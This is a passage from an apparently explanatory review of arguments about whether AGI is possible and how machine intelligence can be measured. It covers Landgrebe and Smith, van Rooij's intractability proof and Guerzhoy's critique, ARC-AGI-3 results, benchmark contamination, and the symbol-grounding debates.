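- A simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, that means roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all this.
- Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain. It would not predict what happens in an open environment.

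The first answer is right about the principle's status. The second is a good reason not to expect an exact copy of anybody's brain, but Chalmers's emulation argument requires only approximately human behaviour. The third sets too high a standard for the simulation. A simulated brain that received sights and sounds and controlled a voice would have to cope with its environment, which the original brain does without predicting everything that will happen. Landgrebe and Smith also say they never claimed that a complex system would be impossible to compute once its equations and starting state were known. They and Deutsch could therefore both be right, and the disagreement about AGI would be over whether engineers need such a model at all.

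### From a missing model to a missing ability

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, thinks they do not. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), he examines the 2022 book's argument premise by premise and finds that it depends on the claim that only a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system" could produce human-level intelligence.

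Rapaport first asks what it means to say that nobody "can" model such a system. Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is a logical impossibility, so no future discovery will change it. Landgrebe and Smith say that theirs is a mathematical impossibility too, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. They repeatedly write of "known" or "existing" mathematics, which leaves room for new mathematics. To rule that out, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Before Newton and Leibniz, physicists could have dismissed the idea of calculus in the same way. One of the textbooks that Landgrebe and Smith rely on also describes complex systems as algorithmic.

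Even if a complete model of the brain is out of reach, Rapaport points out, AGI requires only human-level results, by whatever method, and not the results of any particular person. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable either, and that the relevant measure is the total number of serious accidents, which need not be zero.

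Engineers also build many things they cannot model completely. Landgrebe and Smith themselves include steam engines and computers among their examples of systems too complex for full mathematical analysis. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

Landgrebe and Smith answer this appeal to partial models by saying that any approximation of a complex system will diverge from the real system exponentially fast. For example, small errors in today's measurements make a weather forecast for a particular day next month useless, though the simulated weather for that day may still be realistic. Similarly, the growing error would make a program useless for predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but it matters much less for holding a sensible conversation, because many different replies would be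 sensible.

Machine learning weakens the argument further, because developers can train a network without a theory of what they want it to do, as long as they can measure success during training. Landgrebe and Smith know this, and describe the result as a huge implicit model. They reply that training still needs a representative sample of human behaviour. But a learner does not always need a record of the behaviour it has to match. The backgammon program that Dreyfus discussed improved by playing against itself, with winning as the measure of success, rather than by imitating other players. Human brains also evolved without a sample of human behaviour to copy.

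None of this proves that present methods will produce AGI. In 2023, Rapaport doubted that statistical learning would be enough by itself and wanted to combine it with programs that reason explicitly about common sense. He objects that Landgrebe and Smith rule out one route to human-level AI and conclude that no route exists. Even if nobody can model the whole brain, it does not follow that no machine can match human abilities, unless modelling the brain is the only way to build such a machine.

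### Where complex systems should defeat machines

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail benchmarks if developers keep the test material out of the training data, renew it continually and prevent anyone from tuning systems to it, because they think no machine can handle sequences of text that were not in its training data. They admit that the flaws they find in existing benchmarks would not prove AGI impossible, and that models still score above zero on tests that guard against leaked answers.

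Read literally, the prediction has already failed. OpenAI's systems have produced new mathematical proofs, many of which computers have checked, and the first solution to an open problem cannot have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics is a logic system with exact rules, while their argument concerns open-ended life. Their argument would then have to be tested on conversation and practical work.

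The evidence for Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's claims about the limits of training data is mixed. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, as Rapaport quotes it, they say that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to reply appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expect computers to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or to miss a pun. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute Turing tests is evidence against this, though a chat with a stranger covers only a small part of what people do with language. In 2026 they add that no relevant training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how behind much of what people do. Yet Physical Intelligence's household robot learned partly from recordings of housework and managed some jobs in unfamiliar homes, though it made many mistakes.

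A harder test would be work that lasts for months while the customers, rules and aims keep changing. If successive generations of machines kept failing at such work while people under the same conditions succeeded, that would be real evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will ever succeed. Failure by one generation would not be enough, because their claim covers all future machines.

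### A theorem about learning

Rapaport could not find a mathematical proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book, but a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij offers one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and that a program which behaves like a person therefore exists, but argue that nobody can find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

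Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*². For an input of size 100, *n*² is 10,000. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation together with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

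probability of human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(*n*)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, a program that chose at random would pick one of them 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by a small margin, ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

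#### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The rest of the proof connects this result to Dr Ingenia's problem:

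1. Suppose that she has a fast method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give them to M.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does clearly better than a coin, a good short program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none exists.
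5. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible.
6. So there is no such method as M.

Hirahara's result, like most results of this kind, depends on the assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look like a mind but is nothing like one. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning, because people use these in an unlimited range of situations too. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

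#### Which data the proof covers

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts the result about Perfect-vs-Chance but finds a mistake in the second step. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, but Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, which is a particular and highly structured kind of data. A method that predicts human chess moves, for example, can use the rules of chess. Nothing guarantees that such a method would work on arbitrary strings, so nobody can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

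Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the theorem is sound if Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from any data. But it then shows only that some patterns that look learnable cannot be learned in practice, which specialists have known since the 1980s. The theorem would be important if the method had to learn only from human behaviour, but van Rooij and her colleagues have not proved it for that case.

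He supports the objection by changing the example. The mathematics would be the same if the situations were photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the behaviours were the labels. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do it more than a decade ago. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. A problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, but not if all the cities lie along one straight road.

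Van Rooij and her colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and so face a harder task. Guerzhoy replies that they made Dr Ingenia's task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring her method to succeed with every kind of data. Her task may therefore be harder than the real one.

The proof might be repaired if human behaviour contained patterns that nobody can learn. People with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, including the scrambling functions that cryptographers design to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the written working, which a machine could learn from, and that programmers have probably already published code for such procedures. A person who had not been told the procedure could not predict the results either, so failing to predict them would not put a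 machine below the human standard.

A successful proof would also have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and to allow for a learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to pictures. A structure equally suited to human behaviour in general may or may not exist. Guerzhoy claims only that it remains open whether learning human-level intelligence is feasible.

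Guerzhoy has since added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Evolution is a physical process, and it produced beings who use language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either the assumption about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This challenges the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is weaker against van Rooij and her colleagues, because their theorem concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked. They could also reply that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, while their claim is about the next few decades.

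#### How the theorem could fail in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems will look human-like in casual tests but very different in rigorous ones. They predict that no amount of improvement will change this, because the systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". However, a system could be wrong in that many situations and still perform excellently. If 100 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a system that was wrong in only one in a million of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁴.

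The standard in the theorem itself is much harder for its defenders to meet, because it implies that no feasible method will reliably do even slightly better than chance once situations are complex enough. Language models already do far better than chance at predicting human writing, which is a large sample of human behaviour. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, random guessing would get the next word right only once in 20,000 attempts. Van Rooij and her colleagues can reply that the theorem allows success in simple situations and that the difficulty arises as complexity grows. But intractability is a claim about how difficulty grows, and the theorem does not establish the level of complexity at which a real system will begin to fail. They say that situations of ordinary human complexity are already past that point, but this does not follow from the theorem.

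Experimenters keep finding differences between people and machines. In the study of news ratings that Quattrociocchi helped conduct, language models gave firm verdicts where people withheld judgment. Such results fit the prediction that machines will behave unlike people, but a machine can do so and still match or outperform them at a task, as Deep Blue did at chess. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit badly with the further claim that performance cannot scale up to hard problems.

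Van Rooij and her colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If they treat every success as a sign of weak testing, no result could count against their claim. A fairer test would fix the tasks and the human scores in advance, then make the tasks steadily more complex. Their argument predicts that machines' scores will fall towards chance at a level of complexity that people can still handle, and that more data and computing will barely raise that level.

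## What counts as matching or exceeding human intelligence

Anyone who tests whether a machine matches human intelligence has to choose which tasks to use, which people to compare it with, and how to combine the results. Researchers make these choices differently because they disagree about what intelligence is. Some treat it as a single quantity, like weight, so a machine either has more of it than a person or does not. Others think it is a collection of abilities, and that a machine can be far ahead of people on some and far behind on others.

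### One number for every agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes the most ambitious single scale. Drawing on a survey of psychologists' definitions, it defines intelligence as success at goals in a wide range of environments, then turns that definition into a formula that applies equally to people, animals and programs. Marcus and his colleagues used the verbal definition to dispute that AGI has arrived.

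In their framework an agent chooses actions, and an environment responds with observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it is best always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good player will notice after a while and may change the guess. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, added up with different weights:

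Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, where the total reward in any environment is capped at 1. The sum covers every environment that a program could describe, including those that involve chance. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in binary digits (bits) of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

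There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns tends to do well in the environments that count most.

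Suppose there are only two environments, the first with a complexity of 1 bit and the second with 3.

| | First environment (weight 1/2) | Second environment (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.1125 = 0.4125 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.025 = 0.425 |

B is slightly ahead. But complexity depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and something that takes one bit on one machine may take three on another. If switching machines swaps the two weights, A scores 0.075 + 0.45 = 0.525 and B scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which puts A far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

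Legg and Hutter call complexity nearly independent of the reference machine. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. A few bits hardly affect the complexity of a million-bit string, but they matter much more here because each bit halves or doubles an environment's weight, and the simplest environments have the largest weights. In the example, changing each environment's complexity by two bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

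Someone therefore has to decide which environments count most. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as a definition whose technical language hides such value judgements. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that building a test from the definition is not straightforward, and there is no human score that anyone can look up to check whether a machine has passed it.

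The formula still helps to show when a ranking doesn't depend on the weights. If A had scored 0.9 in both environments, it would have beaten B under any weights. The weights can change the ranking only when each agent is better than the other at something, which is usually true of people and machines.

Choi instead measures intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size scores extremely high in arithmetic by this measure. But Choi holds that intelligence is always relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and calculates the figure separately for each one, so the formula gives no overall ranking of people and machines.

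### Learning as opposed to skill

Legg and Hutter also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more, but the child may learn faster. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks learning is what matters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it started with, how much experience it has had, and how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

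His reason is that developers can make a system very good at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, yet it may still be unable to cope when the task changes. Suppose a player and a program start with the same knowledge, and the player reaches a certain standard at a new game after 20 rounds, while the program needs 20 million. They are then equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the player is more intelligent. Chen and his co-authors, by contrast, judged chess players only by their final standard.

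Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. A hospital that wants accurate X-ray readings does not care how many X-rays the system needed for training. A machine that learned slowly would fall short of AGI but could still outperform people at many settled tasks like this one.

Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The definition is also hard to apply fairly to people, because evolution shaped the human brain over a very long time and nobody knows how to count this inheritance against a human learner.

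### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this kind of learning. The tests use problems that people find easy and that a system is unlikely to have practised. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published these results in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

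| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% |
| April, in a revision of the March paper | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes the model's moves to the test. The foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Both September scores are for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap between them does not show that the model improved. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, but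 the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

Both scores are useful, the lower for comparing Astra with other models under equal conditions and the higher for showing what it can do with its maker's own tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They also want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, so if a machine may keep notes, the people should have paper.

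Even the lower score rules out a lasting limit as the explanation for the failures of March. It is good evidence that a current system can work out unfamiliar games of this type, but weaker evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, because it does not account for the practice a system had before the test. The foundation tests systems on unpublished games, so developers cannot easily train on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar games. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already worried that ARC would become one more score that developers try to raise. Small games are also a narrow sample of what people do. A shop manager, for example, deals with unfamiliar situations that last for months and involve other people.

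### Levels and percentiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single threshold with a scheme that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the levels of performance. An Emerging system is at least as good as an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system is better than everyone.

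A system can have one level in a narrow field and another for general ability. AlphaGo, for example, is a Virtuoso at Go but has no general level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that the scheme puts the best general systems of about 2024 no higher than Emerging. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the scheme for classing every system as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead.

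Comparing a system with "skilled adults" rather than all adults makes a large difference to the result. Suppose that 5% of adults can translate Chinese, and that a system translates better than one in five of them. It is better than 96% of all adults, including the 95% who cannot translate Chinese, but only at the 20th percentile of translators. An employer who needs a translator will want to know the second figure. Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the levels, now propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That would show whether a system can do what people in general can, but it sets a low standard for specialised work.

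### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their standard on tests that psychologists use on people. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built by studying which test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

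| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score can mislead, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system with 9 points for every ability and a system with 10 points for nine abilities and none for storing memories would both score 90. The second would have a kind of amnesia. If it were told on Monday how a customer likes to be billed, it could not act on that on Friday. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as powerful as its weakest parts allow. If that comparison is right, averaging is the wrong way to combine the scores,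 and GPT-5's zero for storing memories matters more than its total of 57.

The score of zero depends on what counts as memory. Developers often let a model reread a long record of earlier work or search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a missing ability, while Burnell and colleagues would test the system with whatever tools are built into it. People use diaries and address books too, so relying on notes does not by itself disqualify a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also object that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated detail. This objection is more useful because experimenters can check it by giving a system such tasks.

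The profile also omits some physical and sensory abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities, which includes smell, touch and the control of movement, and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six of them. They did this deliberately, to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. A system with a perfect score might therefore still be unable to cook or nurse a patient.

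### One scale or many

Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and suggested that a single factor, which he called g, affects performance on all of them. A single statistical factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real cause, such as the speed of the brain, or only a summary of many overlapping abilities.

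Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In 19 models that had taken the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of this is because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still higher than in people.

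The factor seems to have weakened as developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. Krakauer's results suggest that a single score may not always describe AI systems well, but he calls them provisional, and the three groups had only eight, seven and four models.

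Even a strong common factor among machines would not put machines and people on one scale, because the factor describes how scores vary within a group. The best language model could beat the second best on every benchmark while both were far better than people at recalling facts and far worse at finding their way around a building. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence itself as a collection of specialised capabilities. On this view, there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to be good at the same things as people, and the better measure is how quickly a system adapts to important new tasks.

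Comparing machines with people ability by ability also sets a higher standard than it appears to. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties in their list, which range from perception and attention to social understanding. Few people would meet that standard, and if the faculties were unrelated, the share would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one person in 1,000. The correlations Spearman found between abilities make the real share larger, though still well below half. A machine could therefore be more capable overall than most people and still fail this test because of one weak faculty.

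If there is no single scale of intelligence, "AI exceeds human intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone lists the abilities being compared. Deep Blue exceeded people at chess, and GPT-5 probably exceeded most adults in general knowledge but had no lasting memory of a conversation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes from this unevenness that there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, and favors tracking particular dangerous abilities, such as expert knowledge of viruses. The problem affects superintelligence less, because a system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task would rank above them under nearly any weighting of the abilities.

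### When the test is at fault

Whichever abilities people choose, they need tests to measure them, and popular tests have turned out to be unreliable. SWE-bench contains 2,294 programming problems from real GitHub projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's own automated tests. Companies commonly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, and the best systems scored nearly 80%.

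In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. As Landgrebe and Smith recount, its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The staff also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and solutions were public and had ended up in the training data.

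Bad tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it. Nobody can correct for this by subtracting a few points, because the size of each effect is unknown and probably differs from model to model. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because the auditors chose problems that a model kept failing, and those are especially likely to be flawed.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes unpublished code that its makers obtained from companies. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith treat the drop as evidence that the older scores measured familiarity with the test, but they acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models old and new problems of equal difficulty, judged by how long human programmers need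 to solve them.

Keeping questions secret does not solve every problem with testing. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models, researchers found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 19 points too high. Landgrebe and Smith connect such cases with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

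A contaminated benchmark, one whose questions appeared in a system's training data, is poor evidence of whether the system has the ability being tested. Audits that find contamination are a good reason to give more weight to results the system could not have memorised, such as new mathematical proofs, and to work that users check for themselves.

### One system, several verdicts

One claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

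| What the definition requires | Were the leading systems of that time AGI? |
|---|---|
| Better results than a well-educated adult on many tasks | Yes |
| At least the median of skilled adults on most tasks (Levels of AGI) | No, only Emerging |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Efficient learning of new skills | No; the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition scored 24% |
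| Replacing people in most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that it had replaced them |

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and judged the systems, so other people might fill in the table differently. The evidence is also out of date, most obviously in the row on learning, where GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on a newer ARC test. But the rows would still differ even if everyone accepted the same evidence, because "many tasks" is a much weaker requirement than "all ten abilities".

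The first definition is too weak for AGI, which requires the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks. A pocket encyclopaedia with a calculator beats most adults at many tasks. Requiring 100 points may be too strong, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents mastery of everything tested, which ordinary graduates do not have. A system could score slightly below 100 and still do almost all cognitive tasks.

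Some definitions also serve the interests of the people who propose them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Aguilera Briones argues that governments should ask who wrote a definition, who gains if a system meets it and who may change it, because laws and contracts may depend on the definition.

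The wording of the question can change a forecast by decades. In a survey of experts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of human labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

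## Whether language models understand what they process

Many people accept language models' benchmark scores as counts of correct answers but deny that the models understand the questions. Some argue that words mean something to people because people have dealt with the things the words stand for, whereas a system trained on text has learned only from other words. Others suspect that the models rely on shallow rules that happen to work on familiar questions. The first argument is mostly philosophical, but experimenters can look for shallow rules and have found some.

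### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up each character leads only to more characters. An adult might eventually succeed, as code-breakers have with some ancient languages, but Harnad thought code-breakers succeed only because they already know a first language and a good deal about the world. A person who had to learn a first language this way would never find out what any of it meant.

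A program that handles symbols only by their shape seems to be in the same position. Harnad accepted the Chinese room argument and asked what would make the symbols mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who read its output. The usual answer was to connect the program to cameras and motors in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is most of the problem. If every entry in the dictionary were already connected to the things it described, nobody would need the definitions.

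In his own proposal, a system first keeps copies of what its sensors receive, so that it can compare two horses and judge how alike they are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attaches a name to whatever has those features. Names learned this way are grounded, and the system can use them to define others. For example, if it can pick out horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes" without seeing a zebra.

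Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to learning the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he was criticising only symbolic AI, whereas Searle's argument was also meant to cover networks. A language model is not a symbol system by Harnad's strict definition, because it doesn't combine symbols according to explicit rules. But a network trained only on text lacks the sensory input that his solution requires, so the comparison with the dictionary still seems to apply.

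### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. On this account, understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The request "Open the window!", for example, is about a window, which is not a piece of language. They argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn to connect *e* to *i*, because it receives expressions but never what speakers use them to communicate.

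They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus passes for B in small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes the reply's writer meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied,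 "You're not going to get away with this!"

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make a claim about performance, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The octopus is at a disadvantage to most language models because it has read only the chat of two islanders. People write a lot about bears, sticks and knots, and developers train models on much of it. Text also carries information about how the world is arranged. From enough railway timetables, a reader who had never travelled could work out roughly which towns are close together. The reader might still not know what a town is, but could give a traveller good advice. The two sides disagree about whether advice about the bear requires more than this, and the story does not settle the question.

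Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text. Their second example is a model trained on Java programs without ever receiving the results of running one, and they argue that it could not learn what the programs do. The example does not cover a system that can run its programs and read the output. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many current models also process images and sound. The argument could therefore be sound and still not apply to the systems that people now use.

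### Ants, Luke and Peano

Even a model trained only on text may produce words that refer to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic that happen to crawl in a pattern resembling the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem.

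Luke may know nothing about Peano except one false sentence he read somewhere, which fits Gödel better. He is still talking about Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it in the 1970s.

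Putnam's examples support the same conclusion. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, because their word "beech" refers to whatever experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but referred to different substances.

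Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that language models' words cannot refer to things because the models have no contact with the world. They argue that the models learn from words with a history of use, and that a speaker can refer to an object without having experienced it. On their view, whether "Peano" refers to Peano when a model produces it depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose use of the name goes back to him. They think the model's ordinary use of language is some reason to say that it does belong, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also leave aside whether the model itself, rather than the words it produces, refers to Peano.

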